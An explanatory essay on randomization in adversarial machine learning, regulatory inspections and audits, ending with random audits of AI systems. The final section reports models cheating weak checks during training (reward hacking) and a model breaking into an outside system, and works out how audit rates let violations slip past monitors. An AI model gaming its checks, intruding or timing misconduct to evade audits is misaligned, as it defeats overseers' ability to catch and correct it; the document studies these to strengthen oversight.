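Whether some deterministic classifier can always match a mixture depends on how the attacker is penalized for changing inputs. Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, argued that a mixture can beat every deterministic classifier. Their game has two classes, and inputs of either class can occur anywhere. The attacker knows the classifiers and the probability of choosing each one, and moves each input by up to a fixed distance, following a deterministic rule. It incurs a penalty λ, between 0 and 1, for every input it moves. In a second version, the penalty depends on the distance. The attacker tries to maximize the error rate minus the average penalty.

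Pinot and colleagues first proved that this game has no equilibrium in deterministic strategies: whatever pair of strategies the two sides choose, at least one side would gain by changing its own. The best attack moves inputs near the boundary to the other side. Most of the inputs remaining in the strip near the boundary then belong to the other class, so the defender does better to relabel the strip. Relabeling creates new weak points for the attacker to exploit, so the best attack changes again.

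The defender can instead choose at random between the original classifier and the relabeled one. Suppose λ is 0.2 and the defender uses the original 90% of the time. A change that fools only the relabeled classifier raises the chance of an error by 0.1 but carries a penalty of 0.2, so the attacker has no reason to make it. A change that fools only the original now succeeds 90% of the time instead of always. The relabeled classifier also corrects some mistakes that the original makes without any attack. Pinot and colleagues proved that such a mixture lowers the attacker's payoff for any original classifier, provided the defender uses the original with a probability below 1 but above both λ and 1 − λ. If attacks carry no penalty, λ is 0 and no probability meets this condition.

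Gnecco Heredia and colleagues studied free attacks and proved that for any randomized two-class classifier, some deterministic classifier is at least as robust. Let h(x) be the probability that the randomized classifier assigns input x to class 1. For any threshold α between 0 and 1, the defender can build a deterministic classifier that returns class 1 whenever h(x) is above α.

The best attack on a mixture of finitely many classifiers moves an input from class 0 to the point within reach where h is largest. If h equals p there, the mixture errs with probability p. A threshold classifier errs when its threshold α is below p, which is true for a share p of all thresholds. The same reasoning works for class 1. The deterministic threshold classifiers therefore have the same average error rate as the mixture, so at least one of them is at least as good as the mixture.

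*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with an example. Half of all inputs are at 0 on a number line and belong to the minus class. The other half are split equally between −1 and +1 and belong to the plus class. The attacker can move each input by up to 1. One classifier returns plus only for inputs below −½, and the other only for inputs above ½.

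Each classifier has a 100% error rate under attack. Choosing between them by coin flip lowers the rate to 75%, because the attacker must move each minus input either left or right, which fools only one of the classifiers. The mixture returns plus with probability ½ at both ends of the line and never in the middle. The deterministic classifier therefore returns plus at both ends if its threshold is below ½, which gives a 100% error rate, and otherwise always returns minus, which gives 50%. These two rates average 75%, as the theorem requires, and the classifier that always returns minus has a lower error rate than the coin flip. No classifier can get below 50%, since the attacker can move every plus input to 0, where the two classes are then equally common.

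A mixture can therefore do better than both its members and still do worse than a deterministic classifier outside the set. In another example from Gnecco Heredia and colleagues, every classifier with a straight boundary has an error rate of at least 1/3 under attack, but choosing between two of them by coin flip lowers it to 1/4. The deterministic replacement returns class 1 either when at least one of the two does or only when both do. Its boundary has a corner, so it is outside the original family. If a family already contains all such combinations of its members, mixing them has no advantage. For a classifier that adds random noise to its input, the replacement is a smoothed classifier, which may need a vote threshold other than one half.

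The result of Pinot and colleagues still holds because their attacker incurs a penalty for each change. Against a deterministic classifier, a change either always works or never does, and one that always works is worth any penalty below 1. Against a mixture, a change may work only some of the time, so the expected gain can be too small to justify the penalty. The threshold argument compares only error rates, with no penalty, and applies to an attacker who always makes the most damaging change.

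Meunier and colleagues also proved that, under mild conditions, the game always has an approximate equilibrium when both sides may randomize and attacks carry no penalty. The defender can reveal the probabilities with which it picks each classifier and still do almost as well as if the attacker had to reveal its own random strategy first. This does not guarantee that randomizing helps, because with two classes and no restriction on the classifiers, a mixture does no better than the best deterministic classifier.

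The equilibrium may be very hard to find for real networks. *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022) simplifies the problem to a finite table of known attacks and defenses, which can be solved quickly by linear programming. The resulting odds of choosing each defense are optimal only against attacks in the table.

### Three or more classes

With more than two classes, a mixture can beat every deterministic classifier even when the attacker faces no penalty for altering inputs. Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*, studied how large the advantage can be. Suppose three inputs from three different classes lie at equal distances from one another, and the attacker can move each just far enough to reach the midpoint between it and either of the others. A deterministic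 classifier has to give each midpoint a single label, so the attacker can fool it on at least one of any two inputs, and it can protect only one of the three. A randomized classifier can return each of the two labels half the time at every midpoint, which gives 50% accuracy on all three inputs.

With ten such inputs from ten classes, the best deterministic classifier has 10% accuracy and the best randomized one has 50%. The difference approaches 50 percentage points as the number of classes grows. This arrangement is impossible if the limit applies to the largest change in any single number (the ℓ∞ size), but randomized classifiers also have an advantage in other arrangements that are possible under that limit. In one, five inputs form a ring and the attacker can make each input identical only to its two neighbors. A deterministic classifier can protect two of the five, so its accuracy is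 40%, compared with 50% for a randomized one.

These proofs cover finite sets of inputs, and the advantage exists only if the attacker can make inputs from different classes identical. This is probably rare in image tests, which normally use changes too small to turn one object into another. If mixing image networks helps, it is more likely because the networks that defenders know how to train are limited.

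### The attack that overstated robustness

Pinot and colleagues also tested a mixture of two real networks. They trained the first on adversarial examples in the usual way and the second on adversarial examples made against the first. The mixture chose between them at random, using the first network 80% of the time. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 0.031, they reported 55% accuracy, compared with 42% for a single adversarially trained network. Their theorem did not cover this test, which had ten classes and no penalty on the attacker.

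*Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2022) showed that the attack in this test was unsuited to the defense. The attack followed the gradient of the two networks' average error, as expectation over transformation does. That works when a single change to the image fools most random draws, as with random resizing, but when the networks fail under different changes, following the average can produce a change that fools neither.

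For example, suppose that moving an input 0.9 units north fools one classifier, moving it 0.9 units east fools the other, and the attacker can move it at most 1 unit. If each classifier is equally likely to be chosen, the average gradient points northeast. Moving one unit in that direction takes the input only 0.71 units north and 0.71 units east, which fools neither classifier. The measured accuracy would be 100%, although moving the input one unit north would have reduced it to 50%.

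Dbouk and Shanbhag designed an attack called ARC that attacks the classifiers one at a time, starting with the one the defender uses most. For each classifier, it estimates the shortest path across the decision boundary and adds a large enough step in that direction to the current change to fool the classifier. It keeps the new change only if the mixture's expected accuracy does not rise. They proved a guarantee for ARC that the averaged attack lacks. With two classes and straight boundaries, if all the classifiers were right beforehand and some change would fool at least one of them, ARC always finds such a change.

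They then trained mixtures using Pinot and colleagues' method and ran both attacks. The table gives robust accuracy for changes of up to 8/255 to each pixel value, or 4/255 on ImageNet. SVHN is a collection of photographed house numbers.

| Dataset | Single adversarially trained network | Mixture, averaged attack | Mixture, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 53.6% | 66.0% | 52.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 45.7% | 61.1% | 40.7% |
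| CIFAR-100 | 22.3% | 33.4% | 17.5% |
| ImageNet | 24.3% | 35.9% | 19.5% |

The mixture seemed much more robust than the single network under the averaged attack, but was less robust in every case under ARC. On CIFAR-10, the defender's best choice was to always use the first network. Giving the averaged attack ten random starting points did not expose the problem and slightly raised the mixture's measured accuracy, from 61.1% to 63.0%, because the extra tries only helped the attack maximize the wrong quantity.

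Training networks to have different weaknesses did not solve the problem either. Dbouk and Shanbhag tested three networks that an earlier project had trained this way. Each kept about 87% accuracy against attacks aimed at one of the others, but a random choice among them had only 14.9% accuracy under ARC, compared with 43.4% under the averaged attack. Accuracy would have been at least 67% if no change to an image had fooled two networks at once. Testing each network against attacks aimed at the others is therefore a poor way to find out whether some other change fools several.

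### Computing costs and unknown alternatives

In a 2023 paper, Dbouk and Shanbhag trained mixtures that improved on a single network under ARC. Their method, BARRE, trains each new network on attacks against the whole mixture so far, including the new network. With five small networks on CIFAR-10, accuracy rose from 42.0% for one network to 47.4%. Five networks trained separately reached 45.8%. The error rate could have been as low as 12% if each of the five had been as robust as the first and no change to an image had fooled two at once. It was 53%, so most successful changes must still fool several networks. A better attack could lower the accuracy further.

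The main practical advantage of a random choice is that it takes less computation per prediction, because it runs only one network while a deterministic vote runs all of them. In a test with four larger networks on CIFAR-10, a random choice kept 52.1% accuracy under attack with 1.1 billion operations per picture. A conventional combination that averaged the four networks' scores kept 52.2% but needed 4.4 billion operations. The conventional combination was somewhat more accurate on unaltered pictures, at 85.1% compared with 83.5%. Both methods require the defender to store all four networks.

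Dbouk and Shanbhag also proved that a mixture's error rate under attack can never exceed that of its worst member. This guarantee is modest, but it is useful when the defender doesn't know which classifier is the most robust. Averaging the classifiers' scores has no such guarantee, and the combination can be less robust than any of its members.

For problems with many classes, the best deterministic classifier may be too hard to find. In the finite problems that Gnecco Heredia and colleagues studied in 2025, linear programming finds the best randomized classifier efficiently. Finding the best deterministic one requires solving an integer program, in which the defender either protects each input fully or gives it up. Nobody knows an efficient method for all such programs. Both calculations require a list of every possible input and its probability, which nobody has for photographs.

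Sometimes the defender needs the same answer every time, for example in an important decision about a person. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) describes a way to turn a randomized classifier into a deterministic one by making a set of random draws in advance and always taking the majority vote over them. Every decision then uses all the draws, so the computational advantage is lost.

Chance can also discourage people from trying to manipulate a decision. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025) considers people who change their own data, with some effort or expense, to get a favorable result. The paper looks for conditions under which choosing a rule at random works better than using the best fixed rule. One condition is that even the best fixed rule makes some errors once people respond to it. Another is that at least two rules are equally good but would lead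 people to respond in entirely different ways. Someone who can't satisfy every rule at once then has to gamble on some of them, or may decide the attempt isn't worth it.

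## Surprise inspections of people and firms

Inspectors can punish the people and firms they catch, which the operator of an image classifier usually can't do. Random inspections can therefore deter violations even if they miss most of them, as long as the expected penalty outweighs the expected gain. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) lists nuclear safeguards, food and drug manufacturing and UK food hygiene as fields where unannounced visits are standard practice.

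### The deterrence threshold

Suppose a factory saves an amount g each day that it dumps its waste instead of treating it. If an inspector comes that day, the factory loses the saving and pays a penalty F. If inspectors come with probability p, the factory's average gain from dumping is

(1 − p)g − pF.

Treating the waste gains the factory nothing, so dumping is worse on average when the chance of inspection, p, is greater than g/(g + F), where g is the gain from dumping undetected and F is the loss if caught. With g = 10 and F = 100, the threshold is 10/110, or about 9%. If inspectors come on 10% of days, the factory loses an average of 1 each time it dumps (0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1). It then has no reason to dump on any day, including the 90% of days when nobody comes.

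The factory may know all of this. As in matching pennies, the inspector has to hide only the result of the draw, and only until the factory has acted. Knowing the average effect of the draws helped attackers defeat random resizing, but here knowing the average gives the factory a reason to comply.

The calculation assumes that inspectors always find a violation if there is one when they visit. If they miss half of the violations, they have to visit twice as often, on more than 18% of days.

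The penalty matters just as much. If F is 1,000, an inspection rate of 1% is enough, but if F is 10, inspectors have to come more than half the time. F is the penalty as the violator feels it, so a fine of a million means little to a company that has no assets and can close. F is negative for someone who benefits from getting caught. If capture is worth 5 to such a person, violating gains them 5 even when an inspection is certain, so no inspection rate will deter them.

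### Schedules that firms can guess

In a year of 250 working days, an inspection rate of 10% means about 25 visits. If the inspector makes the same 25 visits on a known schedule, every tenth working day, the factory treats its waste on those days and dumps on the other 225, saving 2,250 without paying a penalty.

Hiding the exact date only partly solves this. Suppose the inspector comes once in every block of ten working days, on a day picked at random. The chance of a visit is 10% on the first day and rises each day that nobody comes, so the factory complies until the visit. It then dumps for the rest of the block, which is 4.5 days on average. Deciding at random each day whether to inspect, with a 10% chance even if an inspector came the day before, removes the safe period. The inspector then has to accept that the number of visits will vary around an average of 25 a year.

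American nursing homes still have a safe period after each inspection, because inspectors arrive unannounced but on a roughly annual cycle. In *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections*, Gandhi, Olenski and Shi (2026) found that nursing homes reduce their efforts after an inspection and increase them as the next one approaches, and that patients' survival follows the same pattern. They estimate that unpredictable timing would produce as much extra effort as 10% more inspections. The researchers put the benefit at about 92 lives saved a year, according to the *Senior Care Policy Brief* (2026) from LTCCC, an American advocacy group for people in long-term care. Both estimates are based on how nursing homes behave under the existing schedule, so a trial of random timing could give different results.

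### Checkpoints at Los Angeles airport

Police at Los Angeles International Airport used to open each road checkpoint on alternate days, so anyone who watched for a few days could predict the next one. In August 2007 they began using a program called ARMOR to decide which roads into the airport should have a checkpoint, and in November to assign dog patrols to terminals. *Deployed ARMOR Protection* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2008) describes how the program works.

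ARMOR models the problem as a game in which the police choose their odds first and the attacker studies those odds before choosing a target. A small example from the paper shows that going first can help the police. Each cell gives the police's payoff, then the attacker's.

| | Attacker picks C | Attacker picks D |
|---|---|---|
| Police pick A | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Police pick B | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

A gives the police one point more than B, whatever the attacker does. An attacker who expects A picks C, and the police get 2. But if the police commit to tossing a fair coin between A and B, and the attacker knows this, the attacker gets an average of ½ from C and 1 from D. The attacker therefore picks D, and the police get an average of 3.5, so they benefit from the attacker knowing their odds.

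For the airport, the program calculates the odds from the damage an attack by each road could do and the chance that a checkpoint there would catch the attacker. That chance falls as traffic increases. The program also allows for several types of attacker, from amateurs to well-financed terrorists. Pita and colleagues give the example of two checkpoints for three roads, one of which leads to little of value. The program might cover the two important roads together 70% of the time and each of the other pairs 15% of the time. Each important road would then have a checkpoint 85% of the time, and the third road 30%. Officers can override the schedule if they have specific intelligence, but the program warns them when their changes move too far from the calculated odds.

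Pita and colleagues calculated how ARMOR's odds and equal odds for every option would score in the game. On one Friday, three dog teams scored 1.37 with ARMOR's odds, while six teams scored −1.47 with equal odds. ARMOR finds the best odds for the same payoffs that determine the score, so with equal numbers of teams it could not have scored lower. If those payoffs are right, its higher score with half as many teams shows how much equal odds would waste.

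The evidence from the airport is weaker. Police made several arrests at checkpoints that ARMOR had scheduled, typically of people trying to bring weapons in by car. Pita and colleagues acknowledge that this was not a controlled experiment, so the old alternating schedule might have caught the same cars. They also did not measure whether any attacker stayed away. They point out that an attacker could gain from the publicity even if caught. Deterrence may therefore have little effect on such a person, and a checkpoint would be useful mainly because it can stop the car.

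### The drunk-driving trial in Rajasthan

Better evidence comes from a trial reported in *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources* (Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues, 2024). It covered 223 police stations in Rajasthan, India, in 2010 and 2011. Each station's chief ranked the three best places to catch drunk drivers. The researchers then randomly assigned 76 stations to carry on as before. They assigned the rest to run checkpoints from 7 to 10 p.m., one to three times a week, for one to three months. About half of the checkpoint stations used only the top-ranked place, on the best day of the week. The others rotated among all three places on random days.

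Drivers had faced almost no enforcement before. Surveyors visited stations in the comparison group on 925 nights and saw a checkpoint on seven. A driver caught drunk lost the use of the vehicle until the case was settled and usually paid a fine of 2,000 rupees, about $50 at the time.

With rotating checkpoints, accidents at night fell by 35% over the campaign and the following 90 days, and deaths at night fell by 36%, although the evidence for the fall in deaths is weaker. With fixed checkpoints, accidents fell by about 8%, which could easily be chance. The difference between the two methods was statistically significant for accidents but not for deaths. (The paper's abstract credits rotating checkpoints with reductions of 17% and 25%, but the results section gives these as averages for all the stations that ran checkpoints.)

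The arrests suggest why rotating checkpoints worked better than fixed ones. At fixed checkpoints, police caught fewer drunk drivers per night as the weeks passed, and fewer where checks were more frequent. At rotating checkpoints, the number caught per night held steady. Since fixed checkpoints had little effect on accidents, drivers most likely changed their routes to avoid them and kept driving drunk.

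However, the drivers did not just move to the nearest unguarded road. At the end of the campaign, police at every station were asked to run one check at the second-best place. Relative to the comparison group, they caught 63% fewer drunk drivers where checkpoints had rotated and 32% fewer where checkpoints had stayed at the best place, even though nobody had checked the second road there before. Banerjee and colleagues think drivers who saw police on one road guessed that the other main road was risky too, and tried the third road instead.

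The trial's accident records did not show whether anyone had been drinking, so the link to drunk driving is indirect. The rotating checkpoints were also both harder to predict than the fixed ones and spread over more roads. A third group of stations, rotating on a published timetable, would have shown how much of the benefit came from surprise.

Banerjee and colleagues also used the results to fit a model of how drivers learn, and simulated other ways of using 20 checkpoints over 120 days. The best unannounced campaign reduced drunk driving by 67%. Announcing the start of the campaign, for example on the radio, raised this to 72%. Drivers then know that the odds of meeting a checkpoint have changed, but not which road has one that night. In a further simulation, where drivers heard the announcement and also knew the police's habits accurately, drunk driving stopped completely. That result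 depends on drivers dreading an encounter with the police enormously, and the model's estimate of this dread was very imprecise.

### Too few inspectors to deter everyone

Announcing the locations of inspections, as well as the odds, can also make sense. The economist Edward Lazear argued in 2006 that police should tell drivers where patrols are when there are few of them, and keep the locations secret when patrols are plentiful or fines are high. The threshold explains why. Suppose there are 100 roads, and speeding on any of them brings a gain of g = 10 and a fine of F = 100 if caught, as in the factory example. With ten patrols placed at random, the chance of meeting one is 10% on every road, and nobody speeds. If police revealed the ten locations, drivers could speed on the other 90 roads without being caught.

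With only five patrols, the chance is 5%, which is below the threshold, so everyone speeds everywhere. If the police announce the five locations, drivers obey the limit on those five roads. Lazear applied the same reasoning to school exams, where pupils who find learning hard may learn more if they know what the test will cover.

The police can do even better by announcing part of the plan. If they publish a list of 50 roads and place the five patrols at random among them, each listed road has a 10% chance of a patrol, and drivers obey the limit on all 50. *Should the Timing of Inspections be Predictable?* (Ball and Knoepfle, 2023) summarizes another result of Lazear's that fits this example. If checks reveal only what someone is doing at that moment, spreading them uniformly at random over only the times when good behavior is wanted produces it with the fewest checks.

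### Inspections that reveal the past

Many inspections reveal past as well as present conduct. An auditor can find last month's fraud in the accounts even if the firm behaves well on the day of the visit. Ball and Knoepfle show that a predictable date can be better than a random one for such inspections.

In one model, a worker on a long project can secretly shirk. The project ends in either a success or a disaster. Work makes success come sooner, and shirking makes disaster come sooner. If an inspection reveals that the worker has shirked, the employer ends the project. Inspections are expensive, so the employer wants the cheapest inspection plan that makes honest work worthwhile for the worker.

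An inspection takes place only if the project is still running on the planned date. This calculation ignores the discounting of future payoffs and assumes that projects end at rate a if the worker is honest and at rate b if the worker shirks. The chance that a project is still running at time T is then e^(−aT) for an honest worker and e^(−bT) for a shirker. The employer expects honest work, so the cost of a plan depends on the average of e^(−aT). An inspection deters a shirker only to the extent that the project is likely to last until then, so the threat depends on the average of e^(−bT). For each T, e^(−bT) equals e^(−aT) raised to the power b/a.

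The following two plans cost the same on average. One sets a fixed date that an honest worker's project has a 50% chance of reaching. The other uses a coin toss to choose between an early date that the project has a 90% chance of reaching and a late date that it has a 10% chance of reaching.

| Chance that the project reaches the inspection | Fixed date | Coin toss |
|---|---|---|
| Honest worker | 50% | 50% |
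| Shirker, if shirking halves the rate at which projects end | 71% | 63% |
| Shirker, if shirking doubles that rate | 25% | 41% |

A fixed inspection date deters shirking better than random timing when the job is mainly to achieve a breakthrough, as for the founder of an innovative company, because shirking delays success and makes the project last longer. Random timing works better when the job is mainly to avoid a breakdown, as for a bank managing its risks. Shirking tends to end such a project early, probably before a distant fixed date arrives, whereas a random inspection could come at any moment.

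Ball and Knoepfle prove that it is best to inspect at equal intervals in the breakthrough case and with a constant chance at every moment in the breakdown case. There is no limit to how many times more the wrong type of plan can cost than the right one. These results assume that an inspection always detects past shirking. If shirking only sometimes leaves evidence, a second inspection soon after the first is mostly wasted, so even in the breakdown case the best plan includes a period without inspections after each one. If inspections are unreliable enough, equal intervals are best in both cases.

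The known schedule failed in the factory example because the dumping left no trace for the inspector to find later. If the inspector could have tested the soil, visiting every tenth day might have been often enough.

### Inspectors who may not turn up

All these calculations assume that the inspector will carry out the plan. But if a plan works and everyone complies, inspections find nothing, and the inspector would rather save the expense. Suppose a visit costs the inspector 2 and catching the factory dumping is worth 40. If the inspector decides afresh each day, the only stable outcome is for both sides to choose at random. The factory dumps on 5% of days, which makes the expected benefit of a visit equal to its cost (0.05 × 40 = 2). The inspector comes on 9% of days, which leaves the factory indifferent between dumping and complying. Raising the penalty from 100 to 1,000 lowers the inspection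 rate to 1% but leaves dumping at 5%.

A long relationship can solve this problem, but it changes which schedule is best. In *Relational enforcement* (Achim and Knoepfle, 2024), a firm's compliance status tends to persist, and the firm reports any lapse and pays a fine for it. The inspector keeps inspecting only because the firm would stop making an effort if it concluded nobody was checking. The firm notices a missed inspection at once when inspections are regular, but when they are random it can't tell whether the inspector is shirking or no inspection was due. Achim and Knoepfle prove that an inspector that cannot commit to a plan gains nothing from randomizing in this setting, provided the firm always makes its best effort and reports honestly.

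An inspector that can commit to an inspection policy in advance does better with random visits than with regular ones. The advantage is largest when a firm can fall out of compliance and recover quickly, because a firm that knows the date can fix problems just before the visit. As these changes get faster, regular inspections must become so frequent that their cost grows without limit, while the cost of random ones falls. Achim and Knoepfle's *The Tension between Trust and Oversight in Long-term Relationships* (2025) shows that random inspections can also arise when the inspector decides as it goes along. This happens when the inspector already has high trust in the other side, which then makes only a partial effort.

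Achim and Knoepfle suggest two ways for an inspector to make random inspections believable. One is to have one body plan the inspections and another carry them out. In German banking supervision, the European Central Bank or the German regulator BaFin schedules audits and the Bundesbank conducts them, so those who decide on an audit don't bear its cost. The other is to inspect a fixed share of a large group of firms and publish the results. Anyone can then check whether the inspector met that share, even though no single firm can tell whether it was picked or passed over at random. The US Environmental Protection Agency's public database listed over 44,000 facilities inspected in the year to April 2021.

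Publishing inspection results is riskier when the inspector also uses them to decide where to look next. *Data-Driven Monitoring and Deterrence in a Changing Environment* (Che, Kim and Mierendorff, 2026) models an inspector who learns about current risks only by inspecting. To keep learning, the inspector checks more than the immediate benefit would justify, which deters violations. But if potential violators see the same data, they can work out how closely the inspector is watching at any moment, and the extra deterrence disappears.

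### Public draws in election audits

In some election audits, officials use a public drawing to pick a random sample of paper ballots, then compare each one with the counting machine's record of it. Colorado has done this statewide since 2017. Counties first lock in their results by submitting a list of where every ballot is stored and a file showing how the machines read each one. People then roll ten-sided dice at a public meeting to produce a 20-digit seed, and a published formula turns the seed into a list of ballots to check.

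Anyone who tampered with the machine records had to do it before the dice were rolled. If they had known the seed earlier, they could have avoided detection by altering only records outside the sample. Once the records can no longer be changed, knowing the seed doesn't help them, so officials can publish it immediately. An election audit also uses each seed only once, unlike an image classifier with a fixed seed. Publishing the seed lets any observer rerun the formula and confirm that officials pulled the right ballots, which addresses the suspicion that inspectors might secretly depart from their plan.

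An election audit can use a small sample of ballots. Suppose one candidate beat another by 51% to 49% in the machine count. If that result has the wrong winner, the machines must have misread at least 1% of the ballots. The chance that 300 randomly chosen ballots include none of the misread ones is at most 0.99^300, or about 5%, however many people voted. If officials find enough discrepancies in the sample, they check more ballots and may end up counting them all by hand.

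Choosing ballots at random does not protect an audit against someone who can change the paper ballots after the dice roll. That person could replace the chosen ballots with ones that match the false records and pass the audit, so officials have to keep the ballots secure until they finish comparing them with the records.

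## Random audits of AI systems

AI systems produce far more work than people can read. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes searching about 481 million transcripts, or records of what its models read, wrote and did. A simple scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. At one minute per transcript, a person working 2,000 hours a year would need about 77 years to review the 9.2 million and about 4,000 years to review all 481 million.

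Developers typically use one AI agent to monitor another, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), by the UK government's AI Security Institute. An AI monitor can read everything, but it makes mistakes, and close expert review is affordable only for a sample. Choosing the sample at random gives every action some chance of being checked, including misconduct that nobody thought to search for. Research on AI control relies on audits that the system cannot predict.

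The list of actions has to be complete, though. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed a set in which the models also had internet access. That set contained one of the four incidents the company eventually found, in which a model broke into a real outside system.

An audit can catch violations, deter them or estimate how common they are. An audit rate high enough for one aim can be far too low for another.

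### Catching at least one violation

Suppose an auditor checks each action with probability ε, independently of the others, and recognizes every violation it checks. A single violation escapes with probability 1 − ε, and k violations all escape with probability (1 − ε)^k. The chance of catching at least one is therefore

1 − (1 − ε)^k.

| Number of violations | Audit rate 0.2% | Audit rate 2% | Audit rate 10% |
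|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 2% | 10% |
| 10 | 2% | 18% | 65% |
| 50 | 10% | 64% | 99.5% |
| 150 | 26% | 95% | over 99.9% |

At low audit rates, the chance of catching at least one violation depends almost entirely on kε, the average number of violations that the auditor checks. The chance is about 63% when that average is one, as with 50 violations at a 2% audit rate, and about 95% when it is three.

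Repeated attempts help the defender in random audits, whereas they helped the attacker against a randomized image filter. Catching one violation out of many may be enough if it leads the operator to stop the system and review its earlier work. At a 2% audit rate, an average of 49 violations happen before the auditor catches one. That may be tolerable if each violation is a faked software test result, but not if a single action can delete a company's records. To prevent that, the operator has to check every action of that type before it takes effect.

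Nothing guarantees that a harmful AI system will misbehave often, whereas a wrong election result requires many misread ballots.

Auditors also miss some of the violations they review. If they recognize only half, the effective audit rate is ε/2, and the chance of catching at least one of 50 violations at a 2% rate falls from 64% to 39%. The chance also changes if auditors sample whole sessions instead of single actions. If all 50 violations are in one session, the auditor reviews either all of them or none, and the chance of catching any is only 2%.

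### Penalties in training

Random inspections deter a factory if the expected penalty outweighs the expected gain from breaking the rules, but an AI system has no money to lose. The nearest thing to a fine is a low reward during training. In reinforcement learning, a computer scores a model's answers and adjusts the model so that high-scoring behavior becomes more common. A penalty can therefore make misconduct rarer even if the model never thinks about being caught. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses "incentive" in this limited sense, to mean a training signal that makes a behavior more likely.

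In their model, a solver produces an answer and an auditor then decides whether to check it, so the answer is fixed before the solver could learn of any check. The solver receives a reward r_A if it behaved well or if nobody checked, and a lower reward r_M if the auditor caught it misbehaving. Misbehaving also brings an extra gain Ω, because ordinary training often rewards answers that are persuasive but wrong. With audit probability p, the solver's average advantage from behaving well is

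p(r_A − r_M) − Ω.

The solver does better by behaving well when p is above Ω/(r_A − r_M). If the gain Ω is 1 and the gap between the two rewards is 10, the threshold is 10%. The factory's threshold also had the gain in the denominator because a factory caught dumping lost its saving, whereas the solver keeps Ω even when the auditor catches it.

Experiments with random audits in training have had mixed results. In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on programming problems with a weak automatic check that it could pass by cheating. A stronger check could detect the cheating but required too many resources to run on every answer. The model initially cheated in about 24% of its answers. When the researchers ran the stronger check on a random 33% of the answers that had passed the weak one, cheating rose to between 46% and 56% by the end of training.

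The deterrence calculation explains much of this. An answer that passed earned 3.5, an honest failure earned 0.5, and a caught cheat earned −2.5. At a 33% audit rate, cheating earned an average of 0.67 × 3.5 − 0.33 × 2.5 ≈ 1.5, which is three times the reward for failing honestly. The audit rate would have to exceed 50% before cheating earned less. (This ignores how the training method rescales rewards.)

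A larger penalty can make up for a low audit rate, but it causes other problems. The training method in this experiment scored each answer relative to other answers to the same problem, which limits how much any one penalty can count against an answer, however large the penalty is. In an arithmetic task, Li and colleagues audited 28% of answers and set the penalty for a caught cheat high enough to have the same average effect on rewards as auditing every answer with a moderate penalty. Cheating fell, but the model's accuracy on new problems ended 6 to 12 percentage points below that of their best method, while auditing every answer came within about two points of it. Rare, very large penalties appear to have made the training too noisy.

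Their best method started with the groups in which the fewest answers had passed, rather than choosing individual answers at random, because an uncaught cheat has the most influence there. In a group of 16, a lone passing answer scores 3.75 standard deviations above the group's average, whereas if twelve answers pass, each scores 0.56 above it. On the programming problems, this method reduced cheating to nearly zero within about ten training steps and needed about half as many strong checks as random auditing.

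Random audits did better in *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026), which trained small language models to write answers that a cheap scoring model rated highly. Each answer had some probability of an audit, which replaced the cheap score with a more accurate one and imposed a fine if the cheap score had been much too generous. With the average fine held constant, the trained models' answers won about 4 percentage points more of their comparisons when the audit rate was 20% than when it was 2% with fines ten times as large. The simple theory of deterrence predicts no difference, because it assumes that only the average fine matters. Rare audits with severe fines were barely better than no audits.

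That comparison does not isolate the effect of the fine, because every audit also gave the model a more accurate score to learn from, and frequent audits did this ten times as often. Random audits were as effective per audit as audits targeted at suspicious answers. This differs from the result of Li and colleagues' experiment, so the value of targeting seems to depend on the training method and the task. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes a smaller test in which a model had to replace digits according to given rules and could cheat by copying a misleading hint. Auditing a random 25%, 50% or 100% of accepted answers, combined with correcting the training signal, reduced cheating and increased the share of correct answers at all three rates.

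All these penalties work by changing the model. Once training has ended, catching a violation doesn't change the model unless the developer trains it again. The developer can still restrict the system's access or withdraw it from use, but this deters violations only if the system anticipates the consequence and acts as though it matters, which none of these experiments tested. Training can discourage only the violations the auditor recognizes, so a wrong answer that also fools the auditor keeps its reward.

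### Committing to an audit rate

Agarwal and colleagues also give the auditor something to gain and lose. It receives r_catch for catching a bad answer, loses r_fp for flagging a good one, and pays r_audit for every check. When each side responds to the other, the only balance point has an audit rate of Ω/(r_A − r_M) and a share of good answers equal to

(r_catch − r_audit)/(r_catch + r_fp).

Suppose the auditor gains 10 for a catch, loses 2 for a false alarm and loses 1 for each check. The share of good answers is then 9/12, or 75%, regardless of the solver's penalty. Doubling the gap between r_A and r_M halves the audit rate but still leaves a quarter of the answers bad, just as a higher fine did not reduce dumping when the inspector decided afresh each day. To get fewer bad answers, the designer has to change the auditor's rewards. If the auditor gains 100 for a catch instead of 10, the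 share of good answers rises to 97%.

Models that learn in small steps may never settle at this balance point, so Agarwal and colleagues let a third program adjust both sides' rewards during training. They tried this on two language models with 7 billion parameters each. The solver wrote a program or declined to, and the auditor either wrote a test meant to make the program fail or let it pass. The share of problems on which the solver submitted a wrong program fell from 62% to 29%. It stayed at about 60% with fixed rewards, and at 62% when the solver trained alone. On a separate set of problems, the solver with adjusted rewards also submitted fewer wrong programs than one with fixed rewards (57% compared with 84%), but it declined so often that it solved fewer problems too. These figures come from a single training run per method, and they are evidence for adjusting rewards more than for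 random audits, because the auditor learned when to check instead of following a set rate.

The weakness of heavy penalties disappears if the auditor can commit to its audit rate in advance. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) studies this case with a model of people, not AI systems, who apply for benefits or loans and may misreport their circumstances. The agency first announces the probability that it will audit each type of claim. The applicants then make claims such that none of them could do better by switching to another claim. If several sets of claims meet this condition, the applicants make the set that is worst for the agency.

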